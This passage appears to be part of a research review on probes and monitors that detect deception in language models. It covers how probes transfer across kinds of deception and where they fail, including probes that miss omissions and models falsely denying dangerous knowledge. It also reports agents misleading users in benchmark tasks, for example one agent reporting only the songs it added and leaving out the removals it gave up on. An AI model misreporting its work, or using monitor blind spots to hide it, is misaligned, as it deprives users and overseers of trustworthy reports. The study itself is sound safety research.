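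The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how well it did. In a stricter test, they generated a dataset for each of 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12. Matching a probe to the type of deception seems to help, though not reliably.

In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, although its instructions allowed it to play down problems. The generic probe flagged the answer, but a probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

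Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture. No type of training was best on all four test datasets, and the mixture was best on none. One dataset contained models' false denials that they knew how to do something dangerous. Most probes trained on fabrications scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset, so they usually ranked the denials as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of the dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question, so the model's activations differed between denials and honest answers. Whether these denials count as deception is contested, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may say "I don't know" out of habit.

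Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem. In the study, a standard probe on Gemma 2 averaged 0.50 across the four datasets with raw activations and 0.48 with autoencoder features.

*Rift* (2026) is more encouraging. A probe trained only on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and probes also transferred between families of models, though with weaker controls. This is compatible with the other results, because a plain lie is still a plain lie when translated, and a probe that detects plain lies in every language can still miss omissions.

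High overall scores can hide such gaps. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do everyday tasks with email, shopping and music apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order from someone in authority. Another model judged whether the agents' reports were misleading and classified the misleading ones as falsification (a false claim), equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem) or concealment (leaving out a known fact). The researchers then ran the transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on that model's activations, not the agents' own. The probe for falsification scored 0.979, and a combined detector for all three types scored 0.943. But 37 of the 39 misleading transcripts in this test were falsifications, so a monitor that caught all 37 and missed the other two would still catch 95% of the misleading transcripts.

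### Averaging over languages

If speakers of different languages share a concept, translation might help separate it from the words used to express it. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tried this in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 867 categories, such as "author", from 16 formal vocabularies about conferences. They gave a small Gemma model an English description of each category, recorded which autoencoder features were active, and repeated this with a machine translation into French or Chinese. They then averaged only the features that were active in both languages. For "author", three of about a dozen features were active in both English and Chinese.

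They then checked whether categories that the vocabularies' official mappings treat as equivalent had similar features. With short descriptions, the correlation was 0.09 for English alone, 0.39 for English with French and 0.33 for English with Chinese. With longer descriptions, the correlations were, in the same order, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.35. The improvement is promising, but it is based on only 174 equivalent pairs. They also didn't compare these results with those from a second English wording, which might have filtered out unstable features just as well.

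The surviving features are hard to interpret. The automatic labels for the three "author" features describe the fragment "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". The labels may be wrong, or the features may have little to do with authors. Either way, nobody could have found them by searching the labels for "author".

The method is also less suited to contested concepts. If Mopan speakers count honest mistakes as lies and English speakers don't, averaging the two languages might recover what they share, but it can't determine whether a monitor should flag an honest mistake.

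### Concepts that people lack

A model may also have useful concepts for which people have no word. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim compares this to the Korean concept of *jeong* (Kim, 2023). *Jeong* is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic, and grows only with time. She says that to explain it fully, she would have to teach her audience a lot about Korean culture. People have even less in common with machines than with people from other cultures, so she expects machines to know some things that human vocabulary doesn't cover.

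Kim and her colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its activations that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and use it in new positions, which eliminated 96% of the candidates. They also required that AlphaZero's games capture the pattern better than human games did.

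Grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. People rarely do this without an immediate gain. Kim reports that players improved, some significantly, though there were concepts that none of them learned. She doesn't mention a comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

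Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy to check, because players who learn better concepts should win more games. But if a model distinguished two kinds of misleading answer that people had never told apart, they could not use a score to judge whether the distinction was worth learning. They would first have to test whether they could learn it from examples, as outsiders might learn *safuu*, and then decide whether they cared about it.

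In 2025 Kim, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos proposed inventing words, shared by people and models, for such concepts. New words could also help with human concepts, since a word for one kind of deception would not include the other variants of "deception". It might acquire variants of its own, though, as people applied it to cases its inventors had not considered.

### Choosing a variant and testing for it

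The best variant depends on what the monitor is for. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because developers can find and correct problems like flattery by watching how a model behaves. Someone who relies on an agent's reports also needs to know about omissions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted to a playlist, gave up on removing others, and reported only the additions.

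Developers should state what they choose to match a monitor to. *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), does this well. Its probes target knowing falsehoods, and it explicitly excludes deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. It also specifies what counts as evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says it when not pushed to say otherwise, or the model had to learn it to do well in training.

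A monitor for knowing falsehoods can cover some other variants if someone asks the AI follow-up questions, as Smith and colleagues suggest. For example, someone could ask an agent that says it deleted 400 emails whether any are left. If it knows that some are and says no, it has told a knowing falsehood. But someone has to think of the right question. Asking "Did you leave out anything important?" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people can also disagree about what counts as important.

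Developers should then test the monitor on contested cases. They could write a few hundred versions of the cases in the table, changing one detail at a time, and compare the monitor's verdicts with people's. A monitor that flags honest mistakes and passes true but misleading statements detects falsehood rather than deception. People's verdicts would also show how many of them share the variant of the concept that the monitor tracks.

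Using a separate probe for each variant increases false alarms. If five probes each flag 1% of honest reports independently, together they will flag about 5%. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds to give false alarms on 2% of harmless turns. The falsification probe then caught 57% of its targets, while the combined detector, which raised an alarm if any of three probes did, caught 36%.

Finally, results should be reported by variant. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users in 15.0% of the runs that received a clear verdict, and GLM 5.3 FlashX in 14.2%. GLM misled users by falsification more often (14.0% to 11.8%), while Sol did so by concealment more often (2.7% to 0.2%). The overall and falsification differences are small enough to be chance, but the concealment difference probably isn't, and it doesn't show in the overall rates.
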